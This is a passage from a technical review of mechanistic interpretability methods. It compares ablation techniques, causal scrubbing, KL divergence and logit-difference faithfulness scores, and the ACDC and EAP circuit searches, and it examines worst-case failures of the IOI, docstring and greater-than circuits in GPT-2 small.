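Experimenters may add noise, in the form of random numbers, to the embeddings or to a component's output, but this may do almost nothing if the original signal is much larger than the noise. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) instead replaces a head's output with random numbers that match the mean and spread of each dimension of the original. This keeps the replacement at a realistic size, but treating the dimensions separately loses any relationship between them.

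That paper also uses a looser kind of resampling, in which the substitute can come from any token of any prompt in a pool. In the procedure above, the substitute comes from the same position in one chosen prompt. Both are called resample ablation, so the name alone does not show which was used. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) adds that none of the usual methods, including zero, mean and resample ablation, lets the experimenter set the strength of the intervention. The data determine how far the replacement moves a component, and the distance varies between pairs of prompts.

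Resampling has the advantage that each substitute is a signal the component really produces, but the combination of signals may never occur in an ordinary run. In both ordinary runs of the toy model, S outputs three times the embedding. In the circuit run, Q receives an embedding of 1 and a 6 from S, which no prompt could produce together.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this kind of harm spoofing and distinguish it from deletion, the loss of information about x. Spoofing inserts false information, which makes the model treat x as a different prompt or gives later components contradictory signals. Experimenters who want to know whether a component matters are interested in deletion, but either effect can lower performance.

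Their remedy, optimal ablation, replaces the component's signal with the constant a* that does the least damage on average:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M(x; a), M(x))],

where M(x; a) is the model's output on x with the component fixed at a, L measures the gap between two outputs, and E is the average over the task's prompts. They find a* by gradient descent, usually starting from the mean. If the two prompts in the toy model were the whole dataset, and L were the squared difference, a* would be about 4.9.

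No replacement chosen without reference to x can do less damage on average than a*. Drawing signals from random prompts amounts to using many different constants, and their average damage cannot be lower than the damage from the best one. Since a* already contains no information about x, any extra damage must come from spoofing. For the median component of GPT-2 small on IOI, the damage from optimal ablation was 11 per cent of the damage from zero ablation, 33 per cent of that from mean ablation and 18 per cent of that from resampling a random IOI prompt, so by this measure most of the damage from those three methods comes from spoofing.

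Li and Janson also argue that optimal ablation is a fairer test of whole circuits. Under the other methods, an automatic search found circuits that were no larger than the hand-made IOI and greater-than circuits and diverged 70 to 85 per cent less from the model. Under optimal ablation, the reduction was only 29 per cent for IOI and 42 per cent for greater-than. They count this in their method's favour because the hand-made circuits came from careful study of the mechanism. The argument is persuasive only if those circuits are right, which is what a faithfulness test is supposed to establish. Fitting the constants also helps the circuit in a way that resampling does not. A high score shows that the circuit can match the model when the rest of the network is set as favourably as possible, but it may not match when the rest carries signals from another prompt.

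### Causal scrubbing

Swapping signals between prompts is an older idea than the three circuits, but *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at the AI safety research group Redwood Research, did much to establish it as a test of explanations. The post set out a stricter test and argued for replacing signals with resampled ones rather than with zeros or averages. According to *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), the post made resample ablation a common alternative to mean ablation.

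When researchers say that a component does not matter, they usually mean that its signal contains no task-relevant information about the particular prompt. They rarely mean that the model would still work with the component deleted or set to an absurd value. The natural test is therefore to replace the component's signal with the one it produces on a randomly chosen prompt. This keeps the signal typical of the component but breaks its connection to the original prompt.

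Causal scrubbing applies the same reasoning to components that do matter. A researcher has to state which components belong to the circuit and what each one represents. If a head is supposed to detect only whether the first number in a list is greater than 3, its output on a list starting with 5 should be interchangeable with its output on a list starting with 8. The algorithm works backwards from the model's output and makes every swap the hypothesis allows. For each component that matters, it samples another prompt that has the same value for the stated feature, and for the rest it samples any prompt.

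Wang and colleagues' results on IOI show what scrubbing can detect. Suppose a researcher claims that the S-inhibition heads carry only the position of the repeated name. Scrubbing would replace the heads' output with their output on another sentence, where a different name is repeated in the same position. Wang and colleagues' fitted formula predicts a logit difference of 2.31 in that case, compared with 3.30 when the name is also correct. The hypothesis would recover only about 70 per cent of the effect, so the researcher would learn that the heads carry something more. Edge-by-edge resampling could not reveal the mistake, because it keeps the heads' real output regardless of what the researcher thinks it means.

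Causal scrubbing also separates paths that share a component. Suppose head h receives signals from a and b and sends signals to p and q, and the hypothesis includes only the paths a→h→p and b→h→q. A circuit made of edges must include all four edges, so it also includes the paths a→h→q and b→h→p. Causal scrubbing redraws the network as a tree in which each path has its own copy of h and the input. It can then give clean signals to the two intended paths and corrupted signals to the others.

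The algorithm takes a lot of compute because it works on a tree of paths through the model. In GPT-2 small, a path can skip each attention layer or enter one of 12 heads through its query, key or value, which makes 37 options. It can then skip the MLP or go through it, so there are 74 options per layer and 74¹², or about 2.7 × 10²², paths over 12 layers, without counting token positions separately. The algorithm follows only the paths that the hypothesis treats as important, but in the worst case their number also grows exponentially. The same model has only 32,491 edges, and edge-by-edge resampling needs one stored run and one altered run for each pair of prompts.

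Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced. The most detailed hypothesis, which combined signals from up to 51 different inputs in a single evaluation, recovered 72 per cent of the model's performance. Less specific versions recovered 84 and 88 per cent. For induction heads in a two-layer model, a simple textbook account recovered 35 per cent and a revised one 86 per cent. One of the researchers later admitted in a comment to not knowing how to interpret such percentages, including whether a low one meant an explanation was basically wrong or mostly right but missing details. Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, suggested that few people had adopted the method because it was a nuisance to implement and made explanations look bad.

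A false explanation can pass even this test. If two features always occur together in the data, scrubbing does not show which one a component detects. A circuit can also score too high if it leaves out components that work against the right answer, such as IOI's negative name movers.

The edge tests of the three circuits keep the resampling but drop the stated meanings and the separate paths.

### The corrupted input is part of the hypothesis

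Since resampling removes only what differs between the prompts, the choice of x′ determines which claim the experiment tests. The clean sentence about Mary and John can be paired with either of these:

- **Only the names change:** "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to".
- **The place and object change too:** "When Alice and Bob went to the garden, Charlie gave a necklace to".

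With the first sentence as x′, components outside the circuit still carry information about the store and the drink, so the experiment tests whether the circuit contains everything that depends on the names, given the rest of the sentence. If a head outside the circuit raises the probability of a name when the gift is a drink, its contribution remains, and the circuit performs just as well without including it. When x′ is the sentence with the garden and the necklace, that contribution disappears. The circuit itself must then supply any effect of the original place and object, while the rest of the network carries information about a different scene.

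In a matched pair, the clean and corrupted inputs differ only in the details the task depends on. The original IOI and greater-than tests used matched pairs. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso used mixed pairs for their main experiment, drawing the two inputs independently from the task's templates, and reported results for matched pairs separately.

They defend mixed pairs by arguing that Wang and colleagues' explanation of IOI does not involve the place or the object, so changing a drink to a necklace elsewhere in the network should not matter. This is a reasonable demand on an explanation of how the model chooses between Mary and John. It is less clearly fair when the score covers every possible next token, because the object could affect how likely the model is to continue with "the" or "her" instead of a name, which the IOI circuit was never meant to explain.

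Li and Janson's distinction between deletion (removing information about x) and spoofing (inserting signals that contradict it) clarifies the trade-off. When x′ is independent of x, as in a mixed pair, the substituted signals carry no information about the clean prompt, but they are more likely to contradict the signals the circuit keeps. The prompts in a matched pair share most of their tokens, so the substituted signals fit better but also pass on information about x through components outside the circuit. If a circuit fails only on mixed pairs, it may be missing a component that responds to the object, or the contradictory signals may be causing the failure, and the score alone does not show which.

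Benchmarks can at least make the choice of counterfactual input consistent. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) explains that the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark assigns a fixed counterfactual input to each prompt, so every circuit is tested with the same substitutes. Zhang and colleagues likewise treat the replacement rule as part of what they evaluate and specify it alongside each circuit.

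## What does KL divergence measure that other scores miss?

A test run produces next-token probabilities M(x) from the full model and C(x, x′) from the circuit. Each set covers the whole vocabulary, about 50,000 tokens for GPT-2 small. A faithfulness score reduces the gap between the two sets to one number. KL divergence compares the probabilities of all the tokens, while logit difference compares only two tokens and answer agreement compares only the most likely token in each set.

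### The formula and its direction

Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, multiplies each token's probability under the model by the logarithm of a ratio, and adds up the results:

KL(M ‖ C) = Σ M(v) × ln(M(v) / C(v)), summed over every token v.

Conmy and colleagues use this formula to search for circuits, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso use it to test them. The formula uses the natural logarithm, so KL is measured in nats. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise, with no upper limit. At one nat, the circuit gives the model's likely tokens too little probability by a factor of about 2.7 on (geometric) average, and at three nats the factor is about 20.

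KL divergence weights the error on each token by M(v), the probability the model assigns to that token. If the model gives its most likely token a probability of 0.90 and the circuit gives it 0.09, that token contributes 0.90 × ln 10, or 2.07 nats. Each further tenfold drop in the circuit's probability adds another 2.07 nats. Tokens that the circuit makes more likely than the model does contribute negative terms, but these never outweigh the positive ones.

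KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Suppose the model M gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, while the circuit C gives them 0.99 and 0.01. KL(M ‖ C) is 1.61 nats, because the circuit assigns almost no probability to a token that has a probability of 0.5 under the model. KL(C ‖ M) is only 0.64 nats, because it weights each token's log ratio by the circuit's probability, which is just 0.01 for that token.

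### Three scores on the same outputs

Logit difference recovered compares the circuit's preference for the right answer over a chosen wrong one with the model's. If m is the average logit difference, then

share recovered = (m of circuit − m of empty circuit) / (m of model − m of empty circuit).

The empty circuit is the model with every signal replaced, so a circuit that does nothing scores 0 and one that matches the full model's logit difference scores 1. Wang and colleagues' 87 per cent for IOI comes from a simpler score, the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's.

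Answer agreement is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the model have the same most likely token. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* takes the model's answer as the target even when it is wrong, so agreement differs from accuracy. The full docstring model is right on 56 per cent of the harder prompts, so a circuit that was always right would agree with it on only those 56 per cent. For greater-than, where many answers are valid, the paper instead checks whether the predicted year is later than the start year.

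The three scores can disagree completely. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.90, "John" 0.08 and "the" 0.02, while the circuit gives them 0.18, 0.016 and 0.804. The circuit has divided both names' probabilities by five, so the ratio between them is still 11.25 and the logit difference is still 2.42. It recovers 100 per cent of the logit difference, yet its top answer is "the". KL detects the problem:

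0.90 × ln 5 + 0.08 × ln 5 + 0.02 × ln(0.02 / 0.804) = 1.448 + 0.129 − 0.074 ≈ 1.50 nats.

Conversely, when two tokens are nearly tied, the top answer can change even though KL is small. If the model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.49, 0.47 and 0.04, and the circuit gives them 0.47, 0.49 and 0.04, the top answer flips but KL is less than a thousandth of a nat. The table adds a third case, in which the circuit gives the same answer as the model but is much less sure of it. The table uses zero as the empty circuit's logit difference.

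| Model | Circuit | KL (nats) | Logit difference recovered | Same top answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.18, 0.016, 0.804 | 1.50 | 100% | No |
| 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.38 | 21% | Yes |
| 0.49, 0.47, 0.04 | 0.47, 0.49, 0.04 | 0.0008 | −100% | No |

Low KL does not guarantee high answer agreement. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* found pairs of equally large circuits in which the one with lower KL agreed with the model less often. A circuit can also have high KL and still give the model's top answer, as the greater-than circuit did even in the ten worst cases that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found.

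Some accuracy measures would also miss the error in the first row. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) counts a prompt as correct whenever the task score is positive. If that score is the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", the prompt counts as correct even though the circuit would continue with "the". The paper also reports KL, which would reveal the error.

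The probability difference used for greater-than would reflect the names' lost probability, but it doesn't change when probability shifts among the valid answers. Suppose the model spreads its probability evenly over ten later years, while the circuit gives one of them 0.91 and the other nine 0.01 each. Both have the maximum probability difference of 1, but the KL divergence between them is 1.85 nats.

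KL divergence is also never negative, so errors on different prompts cannot cancel out in the average, as they can with logit difference. The average can still be low when the circuit matches the full model poorly on a few prompts.

Because KL divergence covers every token, it also penalises a circuit for failing to reproduce behaviour it was never meant to explain. A researcher who only wants to know how the model chooses between the two names in indirect object identification may reasonably prefer logit difference.

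The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark uses logit difference. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), who introduced the benchmark in *MIB*, argue that researchers had used "faithfulness" for two goals: finding the components that help with a task, and finding all those that affect it, including harmful ones. They therefore plot the share recovered against circuit size and compute two scores. The circuit performance ratio is the area under this curve, so a circuit scores higher for overshooting the model. The circuit–model distance is the area between the curve and 1, so overshooting counts as an error. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* recommends the distance for explaining the model's full algorithm. But even a distance of zero means only that the circuit prefers the correct answer as strongly as the model does, and the circuit that answers "the" meets that standard. Mueller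 and colleagues acknowledge that no metric is perfect and that the metric partly defines the task.

### How KL steers the search for circuits

KL also helps decide which edges a circuit contains in the first place. Conmy and colleagues' search algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), starts with the whole model and tries to delete one edge at a time:

1. Start at the output and work back towards the input.
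2. At each node, take each incoming edge in turn, replace its signal with the corrupted one, and measure the average KL over the task's prompts.
3. If KL has risen by less than a threshold τ, delete the edge for good. Otherwise, put it back.

If H is what remains of the graph at that point, ACDC deletes an edge when

KL(M ‖ H without the edge) − KL(M ‖ H) < τ.

The threshold trades size against faithfulness, as Conmy and colleagues' docstring results show:

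| Search objective | τ | Edges kept | KL (nats) | Mean logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (full model) | – | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| KL | 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| KL | 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| Logit difference | 0.067 | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |

The 258-edge circuit favours the right argument more strongly than the full model does, so logit difference alone would rank it above the model. Its KL divergence of 0.33 shows that its output still differs from the model's. The 34-edge circuit favours a wrong argument on average. Each deletion that produced it raised the KL divergence by less than the threshold of 0.095 nats, but ACDC made more than 1,300 deletions, and the threshold does not limit their total effect.

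Conmy and colleagues also tried other objectives and concluded that KL divergence was the least flawed. It needs no list of right and wrong answers, so it works for any next-token task. It also has a natural target, since the best possible score is zero, whereas logit difference has no upper or lower limit. When an early version of ACDC maximised logit difference on IOI, the circuit's value ranged from 1.5 to 5.0 within a single run, although the target was 3.55. Some later searches pushed it above 15, producing circuits that favoured the right answer far more strongly than the model does.

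"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" compared KL divergence with each task's own metric by measuring how well ACDC separated the edges of the hand-made circuits from all other edges (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). With KL, ACDC scored 0.87 on IOI and 0.85 on greater-than. With the task metrics, it scored only 0.59 and 0.46. On docstring completion, the choice made little difference (0.98 with KL and 0.97 with the task metric). This is good evidence for KL on two tasks, although the hand-made circuits are uncertain.

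KL should also help find components that work against the right answer, such as IOI's negative name movers, because removing them changes the model's output too. In practice, ACDC with KL found them only at very low thresholds. With τ at 0.0575, it found nine heads, all in the IOI circuit, but no negative name movers. With τ at about 0.004, it kept 443 edges and found the negative name movers, along with heads that Wang and colleagues had not included. A search based on logit difference did not find them at any threshold.

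Redundancy is a problem for any search that removes edges. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that if two heads can each do the same job, corrupting either one alone has no effect because the other still works. ACDC will delete the edges of whichever head it tests first, and must then keep the other's. A method that scores each edge separately may discard both. Makou and colleagues suggest that redundancy is one reason repeated searches for the same task return different circuits, because small differences in the prompts change which of several interchangeable edges survive.

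### Faster approximations

ACDC has to run the model again for each edge it tries. Conmy and colleagues' IOI search took eight minutes on a powerful graphics processor when they did not split heads into queries, keys and values, but some of the larger searches took several hours. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these runs with an estimate based on slopes, called edge attribution patching (EAP). For an edge from u to v,

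estimated effect = (u's corrupted output − u's clean output) × (slope of the score with respect to v's input).

The method runs the model once on each prompt to get the outputs, and computes the slopes for all the edges at once with a single backward pass, the same procedure used to compute slopes in training. It then keeps the edges whose estimates are largest in absolute value.

EAP's estimate assumes that the score changes linearly with a component's input. In the toy model used earlier to explain resampling, component Q squares its input, which is 4 on the clean prompt. Replacing the signal from S raises that input by 3. The slope of the square at 4 is 8, so EAP predicts that the model's output will rise by 24, but it actually rises by 33. Similar errors occur in real models. On docstring completion, Syed and colleagues found only a weak relationship between the estimates and the measured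 effects (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were on average about twice as large as the measured effects. Even so, EAP recovered the hand-made circuits better than ACDC on two of the three tasks, while ACDC with KL did better on the third. Running EAP first and then ACDC on what remained improved the docstring results further.

EAP cannot use KL to score edges. It measures the metric's slope on the unaltered model, where KL is zero because the model is being compared with itself. Zero is KL's minimum, so the slope there is also zero and every edge gets a score of zero. Syed and colleagues had to use each task's own metric instead.

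Hanna and colleagues solved this with EAP-IG, a version of EAP that uses integrated gradients. It feeds the model several blends of the clean and corrupted embeddings and averages the slopes. The blended inputs change the model's output, so KL is no longer at its minimum. They used five blends, which makes the method up to five times slower than EAP but still far faster than testing edges one by one. In the toy model, the embedding is 1 on the clean prompt and 2 on the corrupted one, and blends at 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8 give an average slope of 11.2. The predicted rise is then 33.6, very close to the true 33. The close match is partly luck, since using many more blends would give 36.

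Hanna and colleagues tested the circuits from both methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small, with these results:

- On greater-than, EAP-IG's small circuits recovered about 0.1 more of the model's performance than EAP's.
- On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had about 1,000 edges. EAP had underrated the edge from the embedding to the first MLP, which turned out to be essential.
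- On IOI, both methods levelled off at about 0.6 when they used logit difference, while circuits based on measured effects soon passed 0.8. Using KL avoided most of this gap.

Newer methods still adjust the slopes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) replaces the slope calculation with a rule called RelP. In tests with Llama 3.1 models, RelP had the best circuit–model distance on three benchmark tasks and the second-best on two. That distance uses logit difference, so the result does not show whether RelP's circuits have low KL.

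### Why overlap is no substitute for faithfulness

Conmy et al. and Syed et al. judged their search methods mainly by how many edges they shared with a hand-made circuit. Hanna et al. asked whether this overlap predicts faithfulness. They measured the overlap between pairs of circuits for different tasks, then ran each circuit on the other's task.

Faithfulness on another task correlated strongly with circuit overlap (0.86 for shared nodes and 0.83 for shared edges). But much of this correlation came from the extremes, where circuits that share almost nothing fail on each other's tasks and near-identical circuits succeed. Between those extremes, overlap predicted little about faithfulness. For example, the circuit for naming a word's category (diamonds are gems) and the circuit for naming a capital's country had a node overlap of 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1. The category circuit recovered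 0.61 of the performance on capitals, but the capital circuit recovered only 0.2 on categories. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it cannot predict both results.

Faithfulness depends on which edges two circuits share, and a circuit that otherwise looks right can be unfaithful if it lacks one essential edge. Hanna and colleagues therefore recommend measuring faithfulness directly. They also warn that one of their KL-based circuits may have scored well because it left out heads that work against the right answer.

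### Rounding errors in small KL values

A program can calculate KL inaccurately even when it uses the correct formula. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, studied how PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, calculates it. When two distributions are nearly identical, the positive and negative terms in the sum almost cancel, and rounding errors can be larger than what is left.

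Suppose the model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 each and the circuit gives them 0.5001 and 0.4999. The two terms in the KL sum are about −0.00009999 and +0.00010001, so the true KL is about 2 × 10⁻⁸. Rounding in single precision, the usual 32-bit format, can change a logarithm of about −0.69 by up to 3 × 10⁻⁸, which is more than the KL itself. The computed KL may therefore be zero, negative or several times too large. Setting negative results to zero, as is usually advised, doesn't correct wrong values that are positive.

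Circuit searches produce many such values because most edges hardly affect a given task. Yang and colleagues used AutoCircuit's ACDC code to score edges one at a time, restoring each edge before testing the next. They counted a score as wrong if it was negative or differed by more than 10 per cent from a double-precision calculation on the same logits.

| Task | Median edge score (nats) | Wrong in single precision | Wrong in half precision | Top 1,000 edges still found in half precision |
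|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 8.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 19.3% | 81.4% | 96.3% |
| Greater-than | 8.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 45.8% | 6.8% | 69.8% |
| Docstring | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.4% | 54.2% | 95.9% |

Single-precision errors were most common on greater-than, which has the smallest scores, and least common on docstring completion, which has the largest. On IOI, at least 97 per cent of scores below 10⁻⁸ were wrong, compared with 9 per cent of those between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ and none above that. The 1,000 highest-scoring edges were therefore the same in single and double precision on all three tasks. A threshold of 10⁻⁶ nats would misclassify 84 edges on IOI and 25 on greater-than, but a threshold of 10⁻⁴ nats would misclassify none. Each result comes from a single batch of prompts.

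Half precision, a 16-bit format that saves memory, did more damage. On IOI, it gave wrong scores to 341 of the 739 edges in the version of the published circuit that Yang and colleagues used. On greater-than, it gave few edges wrong scores but lost about 30 per cent of the top 1,000, so the error rate alone does not show how much the ranking changed.

To fix this, Yang and colleagues compute KL directly from the logits, as a sum of terms that are never negative. In single precision, this removed all the wrong scores. It cannot fully correct the half-precision scores, because rounding also changes the model's own outputs. Even with KL calculated accurately, the half-precision and single-precision rankings of edges had a correlation of only 0.63 on both IOI and greater-than.

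These errors matter most to researchers looking for edges with tiny effects. The lowest ACDC threshold mentioned above, about 0.004, is about 4,000 times larger than the scores at which single precision starts to fail. Scores for whole circuits are larger still, since replacing thousands of edges at once typically changes the output by tenths of a nat or more. When Yang and colleagues compared a language model with compressed copies of itself that differed by 0.1 to 1 nat, every method that returned a finite value was accurate to about 0.1 per cent. Rounding therefore cannot explain the average divergences of 2 to 5 nats that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso measured for the three circuits.

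## On which ordinary inputs do the three circuits fail?

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso ran each circuit on a million pairs of clean and corrupted prompts and examined the pairs with the highest KL divergence. When the two prompts in a pair matched closely, the IOI circuit sometimes named the giver very confidently, and the docstring circuit sometimes repeated an argument the docstring had already described. The greater-than circuit stayed close to the model on all of these pairs. When the prompts did not match, all three circuits scored much worse, but some of those scores are hard to reconcile with the outputs printed beside them.

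### A million pairs per task

For each task, they drew 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted prompts and paired every clean prompt with every corrupted one. The prompts followed the datasets in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), the ACDC paper by Conmy and colleagues. Those datasets fill each slot in a template, such as the place or the object, with a random choice from a fixed list.

For every pair, they computed KL(M(x) ‖ C(x, x′)), which measures how far the circuit's output diverges from the model's. They scored each circuit by the high percentiles and the maximum of the million results, because they want circuits reliable enough for safety-critical applications.

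The circuits fail on benign inputs, meaning ordinary prompts from the task's own templates. In a typical one, two people go to a restaurant and one gives the other a necklace. Nobody wrote these prompts to confuse the model, and no algorithm optimised them. The search is adversarial only in that it selects the prompts on which the circuits perform worst.

The original datasets pair each clean prompt with a similar corrupted one:

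- **IOI:** the place and object stay the same, and three other names replace the original two.
- **Greater-than:** the event and the century stay the same, but the start year ends in "01". As *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery* explains, such a prompt has no bias against particular two-digit answers.
- **Docstring completion:** the function keeps its name and layout, but some argument names change.

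Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso broke up these pairs for their main experiment but kept the original matching for a second experiment, also with a million pairs. They describe the docstring pairs in the second experiment as differing only in the names inside the docstring. But in all ten pairs they print, three of the six arguments in the function definition also differ.

### How many samples does a percentile need?

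The worst results in a sample may not represent the worst in the whole dataset, so Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso worked out how many pairs they would need to put an upper bound on a percentile.

Suppose they want a value that is at least as high as the true 95th percentile. They draw n independent pairs, sort the KL values from low to high, and read off a value slightly above the sample's own 95th percentile. If p is the percentile as a fraction and ε is the safety margin, they take the value at position ⌈(p + ε)n⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This value is too low only if at least that many of the samples fall below the true percentile. Each sample does so with probability p, so

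probability that the bound holds = P(B ≤ ⌈(p + ε)n⌉ − 1),

where B is the number of successes in n independent trials with success probability p.

For p = 0.95 and ε = 0.04, their table gives 59 as the number of samples needed for the bound to hold with a probability of at least 95 per cent. Since (p + ε) × 59 is 58.41, which rounds up to 59, the bound is the largest of the 59 values. It fails only if all 59 fall below the true 95th percentile, so it holds with a probability of 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or about 95.1 per cent. With 58 samples, the probability would be 94.9 per cent.

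Narrowing the margin ε from 0.04 to 0.01 raises the number of samples needed for the same guarantee to 1,282. A guarantee for the 99.9th percentile, with a margin of 0.0005 and 99.9 per cent confidence, requires 31,236 samples.

This method bounds how often bad results occur, but not how bad the worst one is. Even if the bound on the 95th percentile is correct, up to 5 per cent of pairs may exceed it by any amount. The observed maximum is only a lower bound on the true maximum.

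The formula also requires independent samples, but the million mixed pairs are not independent because each prompt appears in 1,000 of them. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest treating them as 1,000 independent samples, which they consider an underestimate. The bound on the 95th percentile then holds with a probability of 92 per cent (for ε = 0.01), and the bound on the 99th with a probability of 93 per cent (for ε = 0.005). Higher percentiles have much weaker support, since even the largest of 1,000 independent values exceeds the true 99.9th percentile only 63 per cent of the time (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). The matched pairs were drawn independently, so their high percentiles are much more reliable.

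### Matched prompts bring the circuits much closer to the model

The two experiments gave very different results (all in nats):

| Task | Pairs | Mean | Median | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Mixed | 5.15 | 5.12 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| IOI | Matched | 0.59 | 0.42 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | Mixed | 3.91 | 3.66 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Docstring | Matched | 1.38 | 1.11 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
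| Greater-than | Mixed | 2.09 | 2.07 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Greater-than | Matched | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

An average of 5.15 nats means the IOI circuit underestimates the probability of the model's likely tokens by a factor of about 170. At 0.59 nats, the factor is 1.8. It falls from 50 to 4 for docstring completion and from 8 to 1.08 for greater-than.

Matching therefore removes most of the average divergence, but it reduces the maximum divergence much less on two of the tasks, by 40 per cent on IOI and 17 per cent on docstring completion.

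The distributions also differ in shape. The IOI circuit does badly on almost all mixed pairs, and its worst result is less than three times the average. On matched pairs, it usually does well but occasionally fails badly, and its worst result is 15 times the average. One result in 10,000 lies more than 8.9 standard deviations above the mean on matched pairs. The figure is 4.2 on mixed pairs, where the tail is only slightly thicker than that of a normal distribution, for which it is 3.7.

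The matched experiment is therefore the better argument for looking beyond averages. A researcher who saw only the mixed average of 5.15 would already know that something was wrong, but one who saw only the matched average of 0.59 would have no reason to suspect that some pairs reach 7 or 8 nats.

Such pairs are rare. One matched IOI pair in 100 exceeds 2.49 nats, and one in 10,000 exceeds 5.34. Docstring failures are more common. One pair in 20 exceeds 3.29 nats, and one in 100 exceeds 4.57.

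For IOI, some of the difference between the two experiments could come from the prompts' wording rather than from matching, if each experiment used only one template. The ten worst mixed pairs that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso print all say that two people "went to" a place, while the ten worst matched pairs all say that they "had a lot of fun at" one. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), a paper on circuit discovery, lists these as separate IOI templates.

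### When the IOI circuit names the giver

The worst matched IOI pair that they print has a clean prompt that begins "Then, Stephen and Jacob had a lot of fun at the house" and ends "Jacob gave a necklace to". In the corrupted prompt, Jacob and Kelly have fun at the house and Adam gives the necklace. The most likely next tokens, with their logits, are:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
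| Model | Stephen (17.77) | the (14.43) | his (14.32) |
| Circuit | Jacob (20.96) | the (14.43) | his (14.27) |

The model correctly answers Stephen. Jacob is not among its top three tokens, so Jacob's logit must be below 14.32, which makes Stephen at least 31 times as likely as Jacob. The circuit wrongly favors Jacob, and its logit for Stephen must be below 14.27, so Jacob is at least 800 times as likely as Stephen.

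The circuit reproduces the logits for "the" and "his" almost exactly. A matched pair should produce this result, because components outside the circuit still carry information about the house and the necklace. The error is in the names, the only thing the circuit has to handle by itself.

The other nine pairs follow the same pattern, with the model naming the recipient and the circuit naming the giver:

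| Recipient | Giver | Object | Names in the corrupted prompt | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stephen | Jacob | necklace | Jacob, Kelly, Adam | 7.07 |
| Alicia | Steven | kiss | Jacob, Jose, Amber | 6.62 |
| Brandon | Rachel | basketball | Rachel, Jesse, Paul | 6.37 |
| Brandon | Rachel | kiss | Rebecca, Gregory, Aaron | 6.25 |
| Stephanie | Joseph | necklace | Joseph, Nathan, Jennifer | 6.19 |
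| Patrick | Rachel | basketball | Samuel, Lauren, Patrick | 5.86 |
| Joshua | Rachel | kiss | Christina, Jonathan, Melissa | 5.75 |
| Vanessa | Stephen | kiss | Sara, Travis, Rebecca | 5.68 |
| Richard | Erin | ring | Allison, Jose, Nicholas | 5.63 |
| Thomas | Dustin | necklace | Allison, Jose, Amy | 5.60 |

In three of these pairs, the giver's name also appears in the corrupted prompt, so the substituted signals may have made that name more likely. In the other seven, the corrupted prompt contains only other people's names or, in one case, the recipient's, so the circuit must have taken the giver's name from the clean prompt.

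This failure affects a central part of the published explanation. The S-inhibition heads are supposed to steer the name movers away from the repeated name, but here the circuit strongly prefers that name. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso do not trace which heads cause the reversal.

Rachel is the giver in four of the ten pairs, although the prompts draw on dozens of names. The circuit may therefore fail more often on particular names, but ten pairs are too few to tell.

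Zhang and colleagues found a related weakness when they tested the circuit as a set of 26 heads and compared only the logits of the two names. On prompts that the model answers correctly, the circuit agreed with the model 99.5 per cent of the time under mean ablation but only 91.2 per cent under resampling. With only two possible answers, the circuit must have preferred the giver in the remaining 8.8 per cent of cases. It may therefore name the giver far more often than the extreme KL values suggest.

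### When the docstring circuit repeats itself

The worst matched docstring pair that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso print is for a function called date, whose arguments are options, result, context, user, tag and error, in that order. The docstring has already described context and user, so the next argument should be "tag". This is also the model's top prediction, about 200 times as likely as the second, "tags".

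The circuit's top prediction is "result", followed by "error". It makes "result" at least five times as likely as "tag", which is not among its top three predictions. The KL divergence is 8.73 nats. The corrupted prompt has "result" and "error" in the same places as the clean prompt but replaces "context", "user" and "tag" with other names. The circuit therefore ranks two names that appear in both prompts above "tag", which appears only in the clean prompt.

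The model gives the right argument in all ten of the listed pairs, and the circuit never does. Its wrong answers are of several kinds:

- In six pairs, it repeats an argument that the docstring has already described.
- In two pairs, including the one above, it chooses an undescribed argument from the wrong place in the definition.
- In one pair, it gives "string", which occurs only in the corrupted prompt.
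- In one pair, it gives "value", which occurs in neither prompt.

The repeated arguments suggest that the circuit can find names that belong to the function but sometimes fails to select the one that comes next. This fits the original researchers' results, in which the eight-head circuit chose the right argument on only 42 per cent of the harder prompts. The failures are therefore less surprising than those on IOI, where the circuit had recovered most of the model's performance.

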